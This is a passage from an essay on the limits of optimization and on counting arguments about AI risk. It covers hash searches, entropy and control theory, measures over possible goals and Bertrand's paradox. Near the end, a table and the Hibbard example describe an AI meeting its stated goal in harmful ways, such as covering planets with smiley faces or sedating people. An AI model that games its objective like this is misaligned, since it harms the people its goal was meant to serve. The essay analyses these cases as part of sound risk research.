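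The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how many elementary operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. A theorem in quantum mechanics limits a system with energy $E$ to $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd counts the matter within the distance light has had time to travel, which he puts at about $10^{51}$ kilograms, equivalent to about $10^{68}$ joules. That energy allows about $10^{102}$ operations per second, or about $10^{120}$ over the roughly $3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds since the Big Bang, since Lloyd ignores small numerical factors. At one operation per trial, $10^{154}$ trials would take all the operations that $10^{34}$ such universes could have performed in that time.

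That comparison assumes an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can search $N$ possibilities with about $\sqrt{N}$ queries, and Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, explains a proof that it cannot do better by brute force. The square root of $2^{512}$ is $2^{256}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{77}$, far less than $10^{120}$, so Lloyd's limit by itself doesn't rule out finding some short file whose hash is zero. According to *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the laws of physics allow a one-kilogram computer at most about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. At one operation per query, the search would still take such a machine about $7 \times 10^{18}$ years, some 500 million times the age of the universe.

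Yudkowsky's goal is harder than finding a short file, because the input is the state of the universe. Lloyd estimates that the universe's matter can hold about $10^{90}$ bits. If every query had to process that many bits, $10^{77}$ queries would take $10^{167}$ operations, again far beyond the limit. The agent would also have to read the state of the universe, and its own calculations would keep changing that state.

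Greater intelligence might help with the hash, because these bounds apply only to a search that treats the function as a black box. An agent that found a regularity inside SHA-512 could skip most of the trials. Researchers have found a similar shortcut for splitting an $n$-digit number into its prime factors. Trying every possible divisor takes about $2^n$ steps, whereas the best known method takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$, according to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011). Even with this method, factoring large numbers is so slow that much of the internet's cryptography relies on its difficulty.

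Whether such shortcuts exist in general is an open question, known as P versus NP. The question is whether computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check but can be hard to find. Aaronson says essentially all experts assume that finding is sometimes much harder than checking, but nobody has proved it. The belief that no amount of intelligence could break SHA-512 is therefore only a reasonable conjecture. Without a shortcut, doubling a computer's speed lets it fix only one more bit of the hash by trial and error in the same time.

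Making paperclips is far easier than finding an input whose hash is 512 zeros, because an agent can make gradual progress. It can see that a bent piece of wire is closer to a paperclip than a straight one, improve its methods bit by bit, and reuse them for the next paperclip. Finding an input whose hash is 511 zeros and a single one doesn't help the agent work out which input to try next.

### Goals that defeat physical control

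A **microstate** is a complete description of a physical system, down to each particle. An agent that wants a 7,300-tonne iron tower, about as heavy as the Eiffel Tower's ironwork, to be in one particular microstate has a very small target.

A mole of iron weighs 55.8 grams, so the tower contains about $1.3 \times 10^8$ moles, or $7.9 \times 10^{31}$ atoms. Physicists measure how many microstates are compatible with an object's visible condition by its entropy. For iron at room temperature, the standard value is 27.3 joules per mole per kelvin. Dividing by $R \ln 2 = 5.76$, where $R$ is the gas constant, converts this to 4.7 bits per atom. For the whole tower, that makes

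$$7.9 \times 10^{31} \times 4.7 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{32} \text{ bits}.$$

A tower that looks exactly like this one could be in any of about $2^{3.7 \times 10^{32}}$ microstates, and the agent wants one particular microstate.

The minimum energy required is small. By Landauer's principle, forcing a system out of two equally likely states into a definite one releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. The tower's $3.7 \times 10^{32}$ bits therefore require at least about $10^{12}$ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station delivers in less than 20 minutes. Making 7,300 tonnes of steel from ore takes more than a hundred times as much energy, at roughly 20 billion joules per tonne.

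The real obstacles lie elsewhere:

- The agent may have to measure the atoms. A memory made of iron that stored one bit in each atom would need almost five times as much iron as the tower to hold the results. By Lloyd's deliberately generous estimate, all the computers in the world held about $10^{21}$ bits in 2001. The tower needs about 370 billion times as many.
- It has to act on each atom separately. A machine that adjusted a trillion atoms per second would need about 2.5 trillion years.
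- It has to hold the result. Thermal vibration moves the atoms on in about $10^{-13}$ seconds, so by the time the machine reached its second atom, the first would have vibrated about ten times.

Suppose a better machine could adjust every atom at once, and used Landauer's minimum energy again every $10^{-13}$ seconds to undo the effects of vibration. It would release about $10^{25}$ watts of heat inside an iron tower, which is nearly 3% of the Sun's output.

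How much of the measuring could a cleverer agent avoid? Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a theorem that bears on this. They distinguish open-loop control, which acts without looking at the state of the system (a heater on a timer), from closed-loop control, which uses measurements (a heater with a thermostat). Their theorem says that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

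Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the entropy a controller with feedback removes from the system, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most any controller could remove without feedback (open-loop control), and $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information the controller has about the system's state. Feedback can therefore remove at most $I(X;C)$ more bits of entropy than the best open-loop control.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system whose state is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the system has one bit of entropy. A controller that doesn't measure the state can't reduce this entropy, whether or not it flips. A controller that measures the state gains one bit of information and can flip every 1 to 0, which removes the one bit of entropy. If the sensor is right only 90% of the time, the controller gains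 0.53 bits. The system then ends up as 0 with a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the entropy again falls by the amount of information gained.

In this bound, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ has to be the best open-loop result from any starting distribution, because a controller's measurement changes the range of states it has to deal with, as Touchette and Lloyd explain in the longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. The bound is also for a single step. For a controller that keeps measuring and correcting, *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the known version "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound. Controllers can use what they learned at earlier steps, and simply adding up the bits learned at each step leaves this out.

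The exchange rate also applies to reducing disorder, which is not the same as achieving a goal. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* repeats an observation by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, that maximizing expected utility consists partly of reducing entropy and partly of moving the world towards the outcomes the agent wants. Someone who freezes the wrong lake reduces entropy without getting the outcome they wanted. A few bits of knowledge can also produce many more bits of results. For example, a 50-bit password may be all a sender needs to use a channel that carries a million bits.

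Still, the theorem allows an agent to reduce entropy a lot with little information, because $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ can be large. If the controller in the one-bit example had a third action, "set to 0", it wouldn't need to observe the bit, but it would have to release the heat that Landauer's principle requires. The same choice exists with a box of gas. According to *Do-Divergence*, a demon that sorts $n$ molecules into the right half of a container by opening and closing a door needs at least $n$ bits of information about them. A piston can push the gas into the same half without any information about individual molecules, as long as the heat can escape.

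Iron is an even better example. Iron vapour has a standard entropy of about 180 joules per mole per kelvin, and it loses about 27 bits per atom when it condenses into solid iron. That is more than five times the number of bits needed to single out one microstate of the solid, yet anyone can remove them by letting the vapour cool. Cooling the solid towards absolute zero then removes nearly all of the remaining 4.7 bits per atom, except for some disorder from impurities and defects.

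The microstate is so hard to reach because no ordinary process leads to an arbitrary arrangement at room temperature, not because of the number of bits. Ordinary processes do lead to some tiny targets, such as a cold crystal. An agent could in principle start from the cold tower and drive every atom to its assigned position and speed. It would have little to measure, because it would know the cold tower's state. But it would still have to control $7.9 \times 10^{31}$ atoms separately, and the surroundings would begin to spoil the result at once.

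Probably the most that greater intelligence can do about physical control is to find materials and processes that reach the desired state by themselves. Proteins, for example, fold into precise shapes although nothing in the cell places their atoms individually, and Aaronson thinks evolution probably selected them for folding reliably. But intelligence is of little use if the goal is a particular arrangement that no such process produces.

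### A tower that stands

An agent that only wants the tower to stand has a far easier job. Suppose the tower has 18,000 parts, and each part's position and angle must be correct to one in a million. That takes six numbers per part, at about 20 bits each. The total is $18{,}000 \times 6 \times 20$, or about 2.2 million bits, roughly the size of a small digital photograph. Even if the shapes of the parts and the order of assembly took a thousand times as many bits, the result would be negligible next to $3.7 \times 10^{32}$.

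Almost any microscopic detail of a tower can change without the tower falling. The atoms vibrate, the iron expands in the sun, the top sways in the wind and some of the surface rusts. Gravity and the rivets hold the parts in place, so the tower needs only a new coat of paint every few years, rather than corrections ten trillion times a second.

Yudkowsky makes a related point, that an agent's indifference to some things makes its goals easier to achieve. Suppose a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and the agent doesn't know its position. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of disorder, which the second law of thermodynamics requires the agent to put somewhere else, perhaps in a photon of waste heat. This is fine because nobody cares about the photon. An agent with strong and unrelated preferences about every particle in the universe would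 have nowhere to put the disorder, and Yudkowsky concludes that it could not optimize at all. The agent with a favourite microstate for the tower is less constrained, because it can dump its heat outside the tower.

### The best outcome and a good one

The agents in the hash and microstate examples each wanted one exact result. Most goals allow partial success, and doing well can be far easier than reaching the maximum.

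Suppose an agent can examine $n$ options whose scores are independent and random, and then choose the best. Express each score as a rank between 0 and 1, so that 0.99 means better than 99% of everything the agent might have drawn. The probability that all $n$ ranks are below $r$ is $r^n$. The expected rank of the best option is therefore

$$\int_0^1 r \cdot n r^{n-1}\, dr = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

An agent that picks the best of 9 options can expect to reach the 90th percentile, and with 99 options it can expect to reach the 99th. It doesn't need to understand why some options are better, as long as it can recognize a good one. But finding the very best of a trillion possibilities may require examining all of them.

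An experiment by Aaronson shows the same contrast in a physical system. He tested the computer science folklore that soap films can solve the famously hard problem of connecting a set of points with lines of the smallest possible total length. The films tend towards low energy, and shorter films have less energy. Aaronson put copper pegs between two glass plates and dipped them in soapy water. With three or four pegs, the films usually formed the shortest network, but with more pegs they often didn't. The same pegs could give a different network on each dip, and sometimes the network missed a peg. A film stops changing when every small change would make it longer, even if a completely different network would be shorter.

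Even the hash problem becomes easier if the agent wants as many leading zeros as possible and can choose the file. The best output from a million trials will typically begin with about 20 zero bits, and each additional zero doubles the expected work. Bitcoin miners compete in essentially this way using a related function, SHA-256, and together they find outputs that begin with more than 75 zero bits.

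A good rank is not always worth much, though. In a lottery with one prize, a ticket at the 99th percentile wins nothing. Yudkowsky's original hash goal works the same way, because a near miss counts for nothing.

Another problem arises if the random scores belong to microstates, as in the goal mentioned earlier that assigns an independent random value, say between 0 and 1, to every distinguishable outcome. An agent can only choose an action, such as painting the tower, which might result in any of a huge number of microstates. If an action leads to any of $N$ microstates with equal probability, its expected score is the average of $N$ random values. This average is close to 0.5, with a typical deviation of $0.29/\sqrt{N}$. For $N = 10^{24}$, the deviation is about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. The best of 99 actions would then have an expected score of around 0.5000000000007, so the agent gains practically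 nothing by finding an action at the 99th percentile.

An agent can do well without reaching the maximum only if the score depends on outcomes it can choose between, as it does when the goal is a standing tower. If the goal gives every microstate its own random score, the agent can reach neither the maximum nor a good result, because all its options have about the same expected score. A more intelligent agent would have the same problem unless it could also control the microstates.

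### Goals that only cost a lot

A thousand iron towers cost about a thousand times as much as one, or less if the builders learn from experience. That is a lot of iron, but the cost is of a completely different kind from the cost of the hash. Aaronson compares reading a 400-page book with reading *every possible* 400-page book. Complexity theorists draw the line between costs that grow like a power of the size of the problem, such as $n$ or $n^2$, and costs that grow exponentially, such as $2^n$. If $n$ is 1,000, then $n^2$ is a million, which is nothing to a computer, while $2^n$ has 302 digits. (The rule has exceptions. An algorithm that takes $n^{10000}$ steps is useless, although it is on the right side of the line.)

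Greater intelligence helps most with goals that are hard only because they take a lot of resources. A better engineer uses less iron, wastes less heat and makes fewer mistakes. A good enough one may turn a project that would have bankrupted a country into a routine job. But the engineer still needs iron, energy and time, and intelligence can't reduce these below the minimum that physics requires. One commenter on *Optimization* says he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he could probably build nothing better than a litter. Yudkowsky replies that a nuclear power plant likewise takes an economy and a history of science.

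A goal that is easy to describe can still be hard to achieve, which makes difficulty easy to misjudge. An agent can build a large tower even though the plans fill thousands of drawings, but it cannot achieve the hash goal, which fits into one sentence.

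## What "most possible goals" means

Nobody can check premise 2, that few possible goals require human welfare, without a measure over goals. The simplest measure would give every goal the same probability, but that is impossible because there are infinitely many goals. For example, an agent could want at least one paperclip, at least two, at least three and so on. If each goal on this list had a probability of one in a billion, the first two billion goals would have a total probability of 2, and a total can't exceed 1. Any other probability above zero would also push the total past 1 after enough goals. If the probability were exactly zero, the total would be 0 instead of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the closest substitute, a series of flatter and flatter distributions, none of which is completely flat.

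If infinitely many goals require human welfare and infinitely many don't, the share you get by counting along a list of them depends on the order of the list. Suppose someone lists one welfare-requiring goal, then 99 that don't require welfare, and repeats that pattern. The share that require welfare would settle at 1%. The same goals could be reordered so that 99 welfare-requiring goals appear for each one that doesn't require welfare, and the share would settle at 99%.

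A kind of equal weighting is still possible if we give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases add up to the probability of the whole. Every goal can then have a probability of zero while the whole set has a probability of 1. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), regards this as a severe restriction that may leave too poor a theory of probability. It would also be little use here, because giving each goal a probability of zero doesn't determine the probability of an infinite set of goals, such as all those that require human welfare.

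### Random scores and broad classes

With a finite list of outcomes, equal treatment is possible. Suppose that an agent can bring about any of $N$ outcomes, and people thrive in $h$ of them. Give each outcome an independent random score between 0 and 1. Every outcome is equally likely to get the highest score, so the probability that people thrive in the best one is

$$\frac{h}{N} = \frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

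or 1 in 100,000, if there are ten such outcomes in a million.

This answer doesn't depend on the scores being independent or evenly spread. Tarsney's condition about swapping two outcomes is enough to give each outcome a $1/N$ chance, provided that the agent picks at random between ties. He adds two further conditions, that the distribution rules out no assignment of scores in advance and that there is no chance of all outcomes scoring the same. (An agent that liked everything equally would hardly have goals at all.)

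Suppose a goal gives each of a million outcomes a random score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and people thrive in ten of those outcomes. The best of the ten has an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91, while the best of the other 999,990 has an expected score of about 0.999999. A world with thriving people would therefore satisfy a typical random goal quite well. The agent leaves people out because another outcome scores slightly higher, not because its goal opposes them.

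Even a goal whose best outcome contains thriving people hardly *requires* human welfare, because the second-best outcome almost certainly doesn't contain them and scores only about a millionth less. Suppose we count a goal as requiring human welfare only if people thrive in every outcome that scores 0.9 or more. Then all 999,990 outcomes without thriving people must score below 0.9, which has a probability of $0.9^{999{,}990}$, or roughly $10^{-45{,}757}$.

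The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we distinguish a thousand versions of each world with thriving people, say by the languages they speak, and one version of every other world, $h$ rises to 10,000 and $N$ to 1,009,990, so the share rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1%.

We could also group the million outcomes into just four classes, in which people thrive, people survive but do badly, people die out but other life continues, or nothing lives. If an agent's goal is to reach one of these classes, and each class is equally likely, the share is 1/4. That is 25,000 times as high as before, although the outcomes are the same. With only two classes, thriving and not thriving, the share is 1/2. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay against this whole way of reasoning, points out that this method can give any event a probability of 50%,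 because either it happens or it doesn't.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a good reason to group outcomes, because someone who gives every individual outcome equal weight can never learn from experience. Take three objects, each of which either has some property or lacks it. There are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. If all eight are equally likely, learning that the first object has the property leaves the probability that the third has it at 1/2. Carnap instead gave equal weight to four groups of combinations, in which three, two, one or none of the objects have the property. By his measure, learning that the first object has the property raises the probability for the third to 2/3.

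In physics, the right way to count isn't obvious either. Suppose two particles can each be in a left or right state. If the particles are labelled, there are four arrangements, and in half of them both particles are in the same state. For photons, physicists count only three arrangements (both left, both right, one of each), so the probability of finding both in the same state is 2/3. Two electrons can't share a state at all, so for them the probability is 0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody could have determined this by reflection, and the labelled count, which probably seems the most natural, applies to no known particles.

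A weakness of the four classes of outcomes is that someone interested in people chose them. Someone interested in tulips could draw up four other classes and give a quarter of the weight to worlds covered in tulips. If five people with incompatible interests did this, their quarters would add up to 5/4, which is more than the whole. Only a few interests can get this much weight at once, so we need a reason why human welfare should be among them.

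### Random weights on features

A goal may also combine several concerns. Let $x_i$ be the resources that an agent spends on feature $i$ of the world, and let there be $k$ features, one of which is human welfare. The agent's utility function is

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i f(x_i),$$

where each weight $w_i$ is random and as likely to be negative as positive, and $f$ describes how much a given amount of resources achieves. Human welfare has a positive weight half the time. That sounds far better than 1 in 100,000, but a positive weight doesn't guarantee that people get anything.

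If the agent has a fixed budget and value is linear, so $f(x) = x$, the last unit spent on a feature achieves as much as the first. The agent therefore does best by spending everything on the feature with the largest weight. With $k$ features, human welfare gets the whole budget with probability $1/k$ and otherwise gets nothing. With 100 features, half of all goals favour human welfare, but only about one in fifty of those would lead the agent to spend anything on it.

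The result changes if returns diminish, so that each further unit achieves less than the one before. With $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the agent moves resources between features until one more unit would add the same value to any feature with a positive weight, which means $w_i / 2\sqrt{x_i}$ is equal across those features. Spending on each feature is then proportional to the square of its weight. With $f(x) = \ln x$, where returns diminish faster, spending is proportional to the weight itself. The table shows how an agent with three positive weights would divide its budget.

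| Weight | Linear value | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 29% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 7% | 17% |

Averaged over all random goals, human welfare gets $1/k$ of the budget in each case, because no feature has an advantage over any other. With 100 features, that average of 1% can come from one goal in a hundred spending everything on people, or from half of all goals spending about 2% each. If the budget is a galaxy, 2% may be enough for a good future. Whether the chance of a good future is 1% or 50% therefore depends entirely on the shape of $f$, which we can't learn by counting goals.

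An agent spends resources on every feature with a positive weight only if the first unit spent on each is valuable enough. With $f(x) = \ln(1+x)$, for example, the first small amount spent on a feature adds only $w_i$ per unit, so an agent with better uses for its resources will ignore features with small weights. Half of all random goals give human welfare a negative weight. Agents with these goals would prefer people to do badly, although in this model the worst they can do is spend nothing on human welfare.

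The number $k$ has no natural value. If we replace "human welfare" with ten features such as health and friendship, one of the ten gets the largest weight in 10 out of 109 cases, or about 9%. However, an agent that spends everything on human health might not give anyone a life worth having.

### Weighting by length of description

Infinitely many goals can share a total probability of 1 if more complicated goals get less of it. One way is to write each goal as a computer program that scores outcomes and give a program $L$ bits long a weight of $2^{-L}$.

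This weighting comes from counting programs equally. Suppose someone fills 1,000 bits of memory by tossing a coin, and the computer ignores everything after the end of the program. If the program for a goal takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible fillings express that goal, a share of $2^{-100}$. A goal that takes 130 bits has a share of $2^{-130}$, about a billion times smaller. Each extra bit a goal needs to specify human welfare halves the goal's share.

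How many bits a goal needs depends on the programming language. Any language can be changed so that a program beginning with 1 ends there and means "make people thrive", while a program beginning with 0 means whatever the rest of it meant in the old language. Human welfare then needs only one bit and has a weight of 1/2. Every other program is one bit longer than before, so together they have a weight of at most 1/2. The same method could give a weight of 1/2 to making paperclips instead.

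*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes languages of this kind, in which a very short program stands in for a long one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the paper also describes a machine on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers what this means for Solomonoff prediction, which forecasts the next digit in a sequence by giving shorter programs more weight. After a row of zeros, most people expect another zero. On a "gruesome" machine, however, zeros followed by ones are simpler than an unbroken row of zeros, and the method by itself gives no reason to prefer an ordinary machine.

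*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe without a probability distribution over the goals an AI might get. A distribution that favours simple goals would be natural, but the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) can make a given goal's probability arbitrarily large or small.

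There is a limit to how much two particular languages can disagree. By a result known as the invariance theorem, for any two languages there is a constant $C$ such that

$$|K_1(s) - K_2(s)| < C$$

for every string $s$, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are its complexities in the two languages. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Suppose that human welfare takes a million bits more than paperclips in one language, and that a translator to another language takes 10,000 bits. In the other language, welfare may be up to 10,000 bits shorter and paperclips up to 10,000 bits longer, so welfare still takes at least 980,000 bits more. The doctored language escapes this only because its translator has to contain the whole description of human welfare.

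If human welfare takes far more bits to specify than any translator between reasonable languages, its share will be tiny in all of them. We could call a language reasonable if it has a short translator to some reference language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers this proposal and objects that we would still have to choose the reference language. The objection seems logically correct. Still, most people would agree that a language with a one-bit command for human welfare is rigged, unless they knew of a process that treats human welfare as basic.

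For prediction, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice is a problem only for short sequences, and a forecaster can make any sequence long by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. But a counting argument applies before anyone has looked at how AI systems get their goals, which is when the choice of language matters most. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an agent may never gather the evidence it needs. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, can keep a bad initial bias forever because it doesn't explore enough to correct it.

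*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also objects that if an efficient language is one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and calling a goal simple adds no evidence that an AI will have it. Using simplicity to forecast an AI's goals would require finding the language that fits the inductive bias of training, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others.

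### Goals that no agent could hold

A count of goals may include many that no agent could have. For example, 300 on/off switches have $2^{300}$ possible combined settings. Let a goal be any set of target settings. To specify an arbitrary goal, an agent has to record whether each setting is a target, which takes one bit per setting. With 10 switches, the goal takes 1,024 bits. With 40, it takes about 137 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. With 300, it takes about $2 \times 10^{90}$ bits, roughly twice what all the matter in the universe could hold by Lloyd's estimate.

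Some goals have short descriptions, such as "an even number of switches are on", but most don't. Any language has fewer than $2^{b+1}$ descriptions of $b$ bits or fewer. Even if an agent could use the whole universe as its memory, with $b = 10^{90}$, fewer than one in $2^{10^{90}}$ of the possible goals would have a description that fits. So no physical agent could have almost any given goal over the 300 switches, and the real world has far more than 300 things that could be one way or another.

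This affects the measure based on random scores. An agent could store 20-bit scores for a million outcomes in 2.5 megabytes, so the example with ten outcomes in a million describes goals that an agent might have. But if the outcomes are complete descriptions of the world, almost all the goals counted are ones that no agent could hold.

Physical limits also make the count finite. Yampolskiy showed that there are infinitely many possible minds, but adds that if minds need bodies, the physical limits of computation cap their size. We could count only the goals whose programs fit within those limits and weight all the programs equally, but this is the coin-tossing procedure with a much bigger memory, and the result still depends on the programming language.

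Some goals that require human welfare remain under the restriction, since people have such goals and a human brain can hold them. We can't tell from the restriction alone whether they make up a large or small share of the remaining goals.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the programmer and essayist SE Gyges argues that the restriction should go much further, because almost all possible minds have a negligible chance of ever existing. Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. The creationist calculates the odds of assembling the protein from scratch, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The protein for seeing green, for example, is about 96% similar to the one for seeing red. AI developers likewise build new systems from existing ones and from human data. The comparison is a fair criticism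 of anyone who treats a count over the whole space as a forecast, but it doesn't refute premise 2, which isn't about how anyone reaches a goal.

### Bertrand's chords

Most of these counts rely on the **principle of indifference**, the rule that possibilities we cannot tell apart should get equal probability. John Maynard Keynes, the economist, gave the principle its name, although he was no friend of it. In the 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand attacked this way of reasoning with a puzzle. Draw an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The principle gives three answers:

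- Choose the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint is on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random. The sides of the triangle are half a radius from the centre, and the chord is longer if it is closer than that. The probability is 1/2.
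- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if its midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each answer is correct for some physical process. A spinner that picks the endpoints gives 1/3, straws thrown from far away give 1/2, and a dart that picks the midpoint gives 1/4. Bertrand concluded that the question is ill-posed, because "at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many possibilities.

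The physicist Edwin Jaynes defended 1/2 as the only answer. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the size or position of the circle, so Jaynes argued that the answer must stay the same if the circle is slightly larger or further to the left. Only one distribution of chords meets this condition. Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem, because his calculation assumes that a line crossing one circle also gives a chord in any other circle it crosses. This assumption makes sense for straws, which Bertrand's question doesn't mention.

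Other rescue attempts have had mixed success. Shackel and Rowbottom argue in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that the principle of maximum entropy, under which we choose the least informative distribution, handles the chords no better and leads to a new paradox. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, read the puzzle as a proof that relabelling random events need not preserve their probabilities.

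The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler version of the puzzle that uses cubes instead of circles. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over the length of the side, 1/4 if we spread it over the area of a face, and 1/8 if we spread it over the volume. We face the same choice with an agent whose spending on a feature is proportional to the square of the feature's weight. Suppose that the weight on human welfare lies between 0 and 1, and that people are safe if it is at least 1/2. The probability that people are safe is 1/2 if we spread it evenly over the weight, but 3/4 if we spread it evenly over the spending.

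The principle is still useful. If a prize is behind one of three doors, nobody worries that describing the doors differently would change the answer from 1/3. In a later book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel proposes a more general principle that limits where indifference applies. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If a machine in the factory cuts each edge to a random length, we should spread the probability evenly over the length, because the length explains the area and the volume.

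By Huemer's rule, counting goals is legitimate only if goals explain an AI's behaviour. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* denies that they do. It argues that an AI learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and that its "goal" is a convenient summary of those habits. Counting goals would then be like counting cubes by volume. If this argument is meant to cover every possible AI, it goes too far, because somebody could build a planner with a separate slot for its goal, and that goal would explain the planner's behaviour.

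In an online debate in 2026, one critic used Bertrand's chords against counting arguments about AI. He argued that a future AI would be a very complicated object, and that sorting such objects by their goals projects them onto a simpler space, as a mapmaker projects the globe onto paper. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is about fourteen times as large. Someone who threw darts at the map would greatly overestimate how often a traveller dropped at random on the globe would land in Greenland. The critic concluded that "random goal" means nothing until we know how the goal comes about. He still thought that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further the count is from how people actually make AI systems, and he did not conclude that AI is safe.

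### Whether nearly every measure agrees

A defender of counting arguments replied that uncertainty about the measure does little to weaken them. There are many ways to assign probabilities to possible minds, and almost none give a large share to minds that value human welfare, unless someone builds in specific information that favours it. If uncertainty about the measure were enough to leave the question open, we would have to be just as unsure whether an AI will devote itself to breeding tulips, and nobody takes that possibility seriously.

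The worked examples support this reply up to a point. Human welfare has a small share if we score a million outcomes at random, if value is linear over a long list of features, or if welfare takes much longer to describe than other goals. The share of 1/4 came from four classes that already mentioned people. The exception is when returns diminish, because half of all goals then give people something even if the list of features is very long. Each feature's average share still shrinks as the list grows.

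The critic replied that "almost every measure" is also a count, so it needs a measure over the measures. Shackel had already examined the same move for Bertrand's chords, under the name "meta-indifference". If we don't know which method someone used to draw the chord, we could treat the methods as equally likely and average their answers. For Bertrand's three methods, the average is 13/36, or about 36%. Adding another method whose answer is 1/2 raises it to 19/48, or about 40%. There are infinitely many methods and no natural way to weight them, so the paradox returns, and it would return again if we averaged over the weightings.

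Averaging over programming languages doesn't remove the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a distribution over universal machines instead of choosing one. If that distribution includes all of them, the method yields the same class of distributions over sequences as ordinary Solomonoff induction.

The critic also gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, since most would produce something like a blob of brain tissue. Yet most of the animals that we know to be that intelligent have legs, because evolution favours animals that can move around. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that favours AI systems which leave people alone, and we can't find out by counting possible systems.

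Some philosophers recommend that people in complete ignorance give no probability at all, or a range that might run from 0 to 1. The defender replied with a bet in which you win a billion dollars if the AI in some separate world spares its people, and lose one cent if it doesn't. Almost anyone would accept, which implies a probability of more than about 1 in 100 billion that the people survive. This shows that few of us are completely ignorant. But the bet is equally awkward for anyone who takes the counts at face value, because someone who really believed that the chance was $10^{-45{,}757}$ would turn it down. The defender avoided this problem by saying that the details of training change the odds enormously, which concedes a good deal to the critic.

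The critic is right that counting possible goals can't give a single correct probability that a goal requires human welfare. But several quite different measures give similar answers for similar reasons, and we can see this without deciding how much weight each measure deserves. Premise 2 holds under two conditions. First, human welfare must either be one item among very many or take many more bits to describe than its rivals. Second, an agent that values human welfare only slightly must give it nothing. The premise fails if human welfare is one of a few basic categories.

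Bertrand's chords suggest when that exception might matter. The three methods put the chance that a random chord is longer than the side of the triangle between 1/4 and 1/2, but someone who uses a ruler and always aims for the centre will draw a longer chord nearly every time. A symmetrical probability distribution does not account for this person, just as counting all lock codes equally does not account for owners who use birthdays. It would also not account for developers who aim for human welfare.

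## What it takes for a goal to include human welfare

Someone who says that an AI's goal will involve humans may mean that the goal mentions people, requires them to exist, or requires them to do well. The table shows which of these are true of four goals that a well-meaning person might propose.

| Goal | Mentions people | Requires that they exist | Requires that they do well | A bad way to satisfy it |
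|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize smiles | Barely | No | No | Cover planets with tiny pictures of smiling faces |
| Minimize human suffering | Yes | No | No | Leave nobody alive |
| Keep eight billion people alive | Yes | Yes | No | Sedate them all and feed them through tubes |
| Let people live lives they would endorse | Yes | Depends on the reading | Almost | Change people until they endorse anything |

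In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that this learned recognition become the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such a motive might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

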